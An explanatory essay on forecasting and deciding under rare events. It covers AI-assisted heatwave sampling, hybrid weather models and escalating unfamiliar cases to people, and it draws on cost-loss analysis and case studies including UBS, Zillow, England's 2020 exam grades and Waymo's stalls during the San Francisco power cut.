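Simulating extremes takes a lot of computing time, because most of it goes into ordinary weather. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce that time, similar to the staged sampling of rare words from language models. The method starts 400 simulations of a northern summer in PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. At set times, a fast AI model forecasts how close each simulation will come to a heatwave. The program then copies the promising simulations, stops some of the others and tracks the probabilities.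 PlaSim still computes the weather, and the AI forecasts only determine which simulations continue.

With 400 simulations, the method accurately estimated the intensity of week-long heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years. Ordinary simulation with the same amount of computation was reliable only up to about once in 50 years. For events that occur once in 10,000 years, the method was usually more than 100 times as efficient, though by one measure it was only about 10 times as efficient for the rarest heatwaves in France. The AI model did much worse on its own. After training on 100 years of PlaSim weather, it gave the wrong frequency even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade.

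Lancelin and colleagues suggest training AI models on the simulated heatwaves, but have not tested this. They also did not examine how closely PlaSim's extremes match real ones, and an AI model trained on an unrealistic simulation would learn its errors.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, turn ordinary storms into extreme ones. They take the real weather two days before the end of a forecast and repeatedly make small changes that each bring the forecast closer to a chosen disaster. They used this method to redirect Hurricane Fiona, which moved north towards Canada in 2022, to the East Coast of the United States. The altered storm had a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Hurricane Sandy, which devastated that coast in 2012.

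The method gives no probability for such a storm. None of the 1,000 similarly sized random changes the researchers made to the starting weather produced anything like it. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

Without knowing how likely the invented storms are, a developer can't tell how much weight to give them in training. Suppose they make up half the training data, but only one real storm in 10,000 is like them. A model trained on this mix could forecast disaster far too often. Weighting the invented storms by their real frequency would correct this, but they would then affect the average loss as little as real ones do. The model would still benefit from the extra examples. Messori and colleagues describe training on simulations of warmer climates as a largely untested way to improve forecasts of record-breaking weather.

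### Combining learned and physics-based models

Hybrid models use physical equations to make the forecast as well as to prepare the data. In the most common kind, a learned model corrects a physics-based model's forecast. If the physics-based model always runs 2°C too cold, it forecasts 43°C on a day of 45°C, and a correction learned on days up to 40°C still adds the missing 2°C. A purely learned model that never forecasts above 40°C would be at least 5°C too low. The hybrid fails if the physics-based model's error changes in extreme heat, for example because the soil has dried out.

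Messori and colleagues find that hybrids consistently improve on physics-based forecasts. In one study they cite, a learned correction reduced the typical error in storm wind gusts in the northeastern United States by 47%. In another, a learned correction reduced the error of a detailed rainfall model by 13% to 16% and did best on extreme events. A system that corrected both a physics-based and an AI model also came first for every variable and lead time in ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition for forecasts several weeks ahead.

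Other hybrids use the AI model to predict the large-scale weather and physical equations to work out the details. Canadian researchers steered the broad patterns in their physics-based model towards GraphCast's forecast, which made the model more accurate and kept its fine detail. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers ran a regional physics-based model inside either a global physics-based forecast or one from Pangu-Weather. The regional model gave useful forecasts of more than 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead with Pangu-Weather, compared with three days with the global physics-based forecast.

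Combining forecasts also helps when their errors are in opposite directions. Over the South China Sea, Pangu-Weather underestimated strong low-level winds and ECMWF's model overestimated them, so combining the two could offset some of the error.

Most of these studies compared the hybrid with the uncorrected physics-based model, not with the best AI model. A learned correction should usually beat a forecast with known biases, so the gains don't prove that hybrids are the best choice. Few of the studies cover weather beyond the historical record, and Messori and colleagues warn that hybrids can still lose accuracy in extreme or unusual conditions. Hybrids are also much slower than AI models, which can run up to 10,000 times faster than physics-based ones, according to Lancelin and colleagues.

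### Passing unfamiliar cases to a person

Instead of improving the forecast for an unfamiliar case, a system can pass the case to a person. If this always worked, it would beat both models in the opening example. Suppose a person has an error of 3 on any case. If Model A handled the 90 ordinary cases and the person handled the ten hard ones, the average error would be

$$\frac{90 \times 1 + 10 \times 3}{100} = 1.2$$

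To send hard cases to a reviewer, the system has to recognise them. It can look for low confidence, inputs that differ from the training data, or disagreement among several models. If a mistake costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and the reviewer is always right, the system should send a case to the reviewer when the system's chance of getting it wrong exceeds $c/L$. If a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, that threshold is 1%.

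The rule depends on knowing the chance of error, which models tend to underestimate on unfamiliar inputs. On three of the image tasks tested by Su and colleagues, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images caught only 12% to 16% of images from new subtypes. If 100 of 10,000 cases were new, such a system would send about 510 cases to a person, including only about 14 of the new ones. A reviewer who sees so many false alarms may stop checking carefully.

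With a similar detector that flagged 15% of the hard cases and 5% of the ordinary ones, Model A's average error would fall only from 1.9 to 1.89. Model B would reduce errors on the hard cases much more, without having to identify them.

Disagreement among models is not a reliable warning either. Žilinskas and colleagues note that groups of separately trained networks give better estimates of uncertainty but require more computation. However, models trained on the same data can all fail on the same case, as the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones did on Hurricane Lee. Checking for unusual inputs also misses concept shift when the inputs still look normal, as rainfall does after the town upstream paves its fields.

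The person may not do better than the model, because someone who has never seen a comparable flood also lacks examples. Goodwin and Wright found fundamental weaknesses in expert judgement of rare events. Shifts can also make many cases unfamiliar at once, so a team that can review the exceptions in a normal week could be overwhelmed during a crisis.

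## What does neglecting rare events cost, and when is it worth it?

Neglecting a rare event makes sense when protection would cost more than the average loss it prevents. This is often true when a decision is repeated many times and each mistake is small, but much less often when one event causes many failures at once, or when the people who would pay for protection are not the ones who would suffer the loss.

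### When protection pays

If protection costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, and the event has probability $p$, the average loss prevented is $pL$. Protection is therefore worth buying when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Under the cost-loss rule, a town should protect itself against a flood when the chance of the flood is greater than the cost of protection divided by the damage it would prevent. If protection costs 5 and a flood would cause damage of 100, the threshold is 5%. When the chance of a flood is 10%, protecting costs 5 and ignoring the risk costs 10 on average. A town that acted on the most likely outcome would therefore pay twice as much on average, even though it would be right on nine evenings in ten.

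If protection cost 20, the threshold would be 20%, and the town should accept the floods. If protection cost 5 but prevented only 60 of the 100 in damage, the threshold would be 5/60, or 8.3%.

Forecasters use the same rule to measure what a forecast is worth to a particular user:

$$\text{economic value} = \frac{\text{cost without a forecast} - \text{cost with the forecast}}{\text{cost without a forecast} - \text{cost with a perfect forecast}}$$

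Without a forecast, the user takes the cheaper of two policies, always protecting or never protecting. A value of 1 means the forecast is as good as a perfect one, and a negative value means the user would do better to ignore it. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that value is always highest for users whose ratio of cost to loss equals the frequency of the event. These users have the most to gain from knowing when to act, because both policies cost them the same.

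Point forecasts serve fewer users than probabilistic ones. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares the two for unusually warm weather one day ahead. The point forecast had value only for users whose ratio of protection cost to preventable loss was between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the probabilistic ensemble had value between 0.01 and 0.71. A user with cheap protection wants to act on a small probability, which a single value doesn't provide. Our town, at 0.05, falls just below the point forecast's useful range. So does Price and colleagues' extreme-heat example, in which preparing relief supplies costs a twentieth of the harm they would prevent.

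### The better model depends on the user

Two hypothetical models show why accuracy is a poor guide to value. Each covers 1,000 days. On 100 of those days, an event occurs that causes a loss of 100 if nobody has prepared.

| | Model H | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 80 | 60 |
| False alarms | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong forecasts | 220 | 90 |
| Total cost if protection costs 5 | 3,400 | 4,550 |
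| Economic value if protection costs 5 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Total cost if protection costs 30 | 10,400 | 7,300 |
| Economic value if protection costs 30 | −0.06 | 0.39 |

Model A makes less than half as many mistakes as Model H, but Model H is the better choice when protection is cheap. When protection costs 30, following Model H costs more than the 10,000 lost by never protecting, so it is worse than having no forecast.

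*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for European cities from ECMWF's physics-based model, HRES, and its AI model, AIFS. In some cities in Southern Europe, HRES caught more of the extremes and was worth more when protection was cheap relative to the loss. AIFS raised fewer false alarms and was worth more when protection was expensive. The preferred model also depended on the place and on whether the forecast was for temperature or wind.

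The evidence is limited. Olivetti and colleagues used five-day forecasts for one year, from March 2024 to March 2025, which is short for a study of extremes. They also checked the forecasts against ERA5, which can favour AI models. But the study shows that which model is better may depend on the decision the forecast is used for.

### Value at risk in 2007–08

Before the financial crisis, many banks measured their exposure to rare losses with value at risk (VaR). A one-day VaR at 99% is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. It doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond that threshold are. A position that gains 1 on 99.5% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest loses about 4 a day on average, but it has no loss at the 99% level. Its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst 1% of days, is about 500.

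VaR also depends on the period from which the bank takes its data. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Makridakis and Taleb (2009) report that the daily changes of the Dow Jones share index had a standard deviation of 0.65% in the 1960s and 1.85% in the 1930s. A bank that assumed a bell curve and used the 1960s figure would set its 99% VaR at a fall of about 1.5%. In a market like the 1930s, the index would fall by more than this on about one day in five. An even larger shift came in 2008, when more than half of the index's daily changes between 15 September and 1 December were over three standard deviations from the mean. Under a bell curve, changes that large should happen about once in 370 days.

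In an April 2008 report to shareholders, the Swiss bank UBS explained how it had lost $18.7 billion in 2007 on positions linked to American mortgages. About half the loss came from "super senior" securities, the supposedly safest slices of bundled debt. For many of these, traders had bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Five years of price data, mostly from good years, suggested that this was enough, so the bank's risk measures treated the positions as fully hedged.

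Besides VaR, UBS blamed its push to catch up with competitors, its reliance on credit ratings, and cheap internal funding that made it profitable to hold large amounts of low-yielding debt. International bank regulators later decided to replace VaR with CVaR in their rules on trading losses. CVaR accounts for the size of extreme losses, but a bank that calculates it from five calm years will still underestimate it.

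### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, bought houses, repaired them and resold them. To make an offer, it had to forecast what the house would sell for three to six months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It then wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them. In November it announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. It expected to lose a further $240–265 million in the following quarter. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected.

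A company that buys thousands of houses can withstand a wrong forecast for any one of them. If each forecast had an independent error of 10%, the average error over 9,680 houses would typically be about 0.1%. But if the whole market rises 5% less than forecast, the company overpays by 5% on every house, and buying more houses increases the loss.

Sellers can make this worse because they choose whether to accept. Say half of the offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If 80% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, the company overpays by an average of 3% on the houses it buys, even though its forecasts have no bias.

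Zillow had other problems besides forecasting. It had expanded its purchases quickly just as price growth slowed, and a shortage of workers and materials had left it with a backlog of houses to repair. Its competitor Opendoor stayed in the business, so Zillow's failure doesn't prove that nobody could run such a programme. But Opendoor lost more than $1 billion in 2022, when interest rates rose and the housing market weakened.

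### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award grades. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, the model ignored the teachers' grades. It estimated how many pupils at the school should get each grade and then gave out the grades in rank order. The share of pupils at a given grade was

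$$P = c + r\,(q - p)$$

where $c$ is the share who achieved that grade at the school in recent years, $q$ is the share predicted from this year's pupils' earlier exam results, $p$ is the share predicted in the same way for past pupils, and $r$ is the proportion of this year's pupils with earlier results on record.

At a school where nobody had recently achieved the top grade, $c$ is zero. If $q$ is 3%, $p$ is 1% and every pupil has earlier results, the formula gives 2%. In a class of 20, that is 0.4 of a pupil, so even an exceptional pupil at the top of the ranking could miss the top grade. The model could keep national results close to earlier years' and still misgrade pupils who were unlike their predecessors.

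On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades, which universities use for admissions, were lower than the teachers' assessments. Four days later, after protests, Ofqual abandoned the model and let pupils keep the teachers' grade if it was higher. Very small classes had received their teachers' grades from the start, which tended to benefit private schools because they have more small classes.

Teachers' grades also contained errors. The share of A-levels graded A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38% after the reversal, so teachers had been generous on average. The government had asked Ofqual to prevent such a rise, which pushed the regulator towards a method that protected the national distribution of grades. Errors from that method could cancel out across the country, but a pupil who takes A-levels once has no other results to offset a wrong grade.

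### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to proceed. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in traffic.

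As the previous section noted, a crisis could overwhelm the people who review unfamiliar cases, and this can happen quickly. If cars send 15 requests a minute and staff can answer ten, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait half an hour. On an ordinary day with five requests a minute, the same staff would have almost no queue.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but it may have counted some more than once, since Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled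 robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo had only about 2,500 cars across all its cities at the time, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable, and suggests that poor handling of the queue could have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them mattered. Waymo points out that the power cut itself caused much of the congestion.

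Waymo's average safety record looks much better. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that, according to the company's data, its cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The closest thing to an outside check is a 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than expected for human drivers. Waymo employees helped write the study, so it is not fully independent, but insurance claims are harder to define favourably than a company's own crash categories.

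Both records can be accurate, because a crash rate doesn't include delays such as an ambulance stuck behind a parked car. If the cars prevent many injuries in ordinary traffic, a few hours of gridlock may be acceptable, but the city would need to know how often such days occur and how bad they can get. An earthquake could combine a power cut with a loss of mobile coverage and far more emergency calls. Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the power cut that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

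Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. That change addresses power cuts, but other problems followed. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo's cars off its freeways after incidents in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). A day later, the company suspended its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

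### Decisions about individual people

Wang and colleagues' objection to predictive optimisation covers decisions such as denying bail, rejecting a job applicant and investigating a family, when they depend on predicting what that person will do. Besides distribution shift, it rests on six claims:

- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, since knowing who is likely to miss a court date doesn't show whether jail or a reminder would work better;
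- developers often train on a substitute for what they care about, such as arrests instead of crimes;
- nobody can predict many social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning;
- technical changes can't fix unequal performance between groups;
- giving people a real chance to contest decisions removes much of the promised saving;
- people change their behaviour to suit the system.

The problem is harder when the outcome is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime if released, and a tool flags 100 people, including ten of the 20. The flagged group has five times the average risk, yet 90 of the 100 would not commit a violent crime. Under the cost-loss rule, all 100 should be detained if the harm of detention is less than a tenth of the harm of a violent crime. But a town that pays for flood protection also benefits from it, whereas detention harms the defendants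 for the benefit of other people, and measuring the tool's accuracy cannot settle whether that is fair.

The main reply is that judges and officials also make predictions, and theirs are often worse. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where the main concern was whether defendants would return to court. They estimated that releasing people according to an algorithm's predictions could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed appearances. These figures come from simulations, not a trial, and rely on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

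This reply is strongest where someone has to make a decision that depends on a prediction. It is weaker where officials could choose a different kind of policy, such as sending every defendant a reminder. It also doesn't answer the objection about distribution shift, because an algorithm that beat judges in New York may not beat them in a county with a tenth of the violent crime.

### When the average is the right target

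For many decisions, it makes sense to do well on typical cases and accept occasional failures. Consider a company that makes 10,000 independent decisions a year, with an average loss of 10 and a maximum loss of 100 on each. Its total loss will typically be within about 3% of 100,000. Rare losses can't ruin it, so it should choose the system with the lowest average loss. A spam filter or a bakery's daily order is close to this case. Protecting against rare cases would also have a downside here, because robust training methods often lose some accuracy on ordinary ones.

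If all 10,000 decisions depended on the same event, the average could be the same while the company faced a 10% chance of losing a million. UBS, Zillow and, during the power cut, Waymo were in something like this position. A developer can look for this risk in advance by asking what would make many of the system's forecasts fail on the same day. When damage is heavy-tailed, it doesn't average out reliably even across independent decisions.

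False alarms are the other reason to tolerate some misses. A town that follows the cost-loss rule with a threshold of 5% will act on many warnings that come to nothing. If each warning carries a 10% chance of a flood, nine in ten will be false alarms, and the town will still be better off. The residents may not see it that way. If they started to ignore 60% of the warnings, the average cost per warning would rise from 5 to

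$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 10 = 8$$

In that case a service might do better to warn less often so that people believe its warnings. In *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) account for this by penalising repeated false alarms. They also penalise repeated misses, because a second disaster can do more harm if people haven't recovered from the first. Both penalties can change which forecast is worth more, but nobody has a precise measure of how fast trust declines.

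Replacing the system with human judgement may not help either. Makridakis and Taleb, severe critics of forecasting, are just as critical of experts. They cite a review of 136 studies in medicine, mental health, education and other fields, which found that statistical predictions were at least about as good as those of professionals, with no systematic exceptions. People also set their ranges of uncertainty too narrowly. In a survey cited by Goodwin and Wright, more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or better, although only about a third of new businesses survive.

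Those comparisons mostly concern ordinary cases, so they don't show that a statistical model is better than a person at recognising a situation new to both. A driver at a dark junction, for example, can see that other drivers are confused too, which is a sign that the situation is unusual.

### Planning without reliable probabilities

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and there may be no reliable one for the rarest events. Makridakis and Taleb give several reasons: forecast errors tend to cluster, their spread changes over time, and nobody can observe a probability directly. They advise planners to consider the size and consequences of possible errors instead, and to make plans that can withstand those errors.

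A rough range for the probability is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose the town knows only that the chance of a flood is between 2% and 20%, and that a flood would cost 100. If protection costs 1, it is worth buying anywhere in that range. If protection costs 5, the answer depends on the true chance, but a cautious town would still buy it, because protecting when the chance is 2% wastes 3 on average, while failing to protect when it is 20% wastes 15.

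Engineers use safety margins for the same reason, designing buildings for earthquakes stronger than any they expect. Goodwin and Wright describe business equivalents, such as holding idle capital and buying insurance. They also suggest checking whether the firm can scale an investment up or down later, whether the investment makes the firm less dependent on its current products or customers, and whether anyone will insure it. Limiting exposure is simpler. For example, a cap on how many houses Zillow could own at once would have limited its losses without any price forecast.

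These measures can be expensive, and they can fail in the event they are meant for. Idle capital earns little in normal years. Insurance pays only if the insurer survives. In September 2008 the American government had to rescue AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, which had sold protection on mortgage debt to many banks at once.

In scenario planning, managers write several detailed accounts of how the future could unfold, without giving them probabilities, and test their plans against each one. Goodwin and Wright suggest creating more extreme scenarios by starting from a terrible result for one of the organisation's goals and asking what chain of events could plausibly produce it.

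Goodwin and Wright acknowledge that scenario planning can miss rare events. One of them ran a scenario exercise for the mortgage business of a large European bank only months before the American subprime crisis. None of the directors raised anything that could lead to such a crisis, and the bank was considering buying more subprime debt. Goodwin and Wright know of only one study on whether scenario planning improves a company's results, and its 22 responses from water companies and 25 from IT consultancies were too few to support any conclusion. They also report that nobody has worked out whether preparing for every conceivable crisis is worth the cost.

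People can also distrust forecasts too much. Makridakis and Taleb wrote in 2009 that meteorologists could predict the weather better than by assuming it would stay the same, but only up to three days ahead. Weather services now issue useful forecasts well beyond that. The journal issue they introduced also included a paper recommending that planners assume no change in global temperature. Planners who followed that advice would have missed a shift that climate models predicted.

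Planners also cannot avoid probabilities altogether. A town that refuses to estimate the chance of a flood still has to decide how high to build its wall. If it turns down an extra metre that would cost 5 and prevent damage of 100 in a flood high enough to need it, it is acting as though the chance of such a flood were below 5%.
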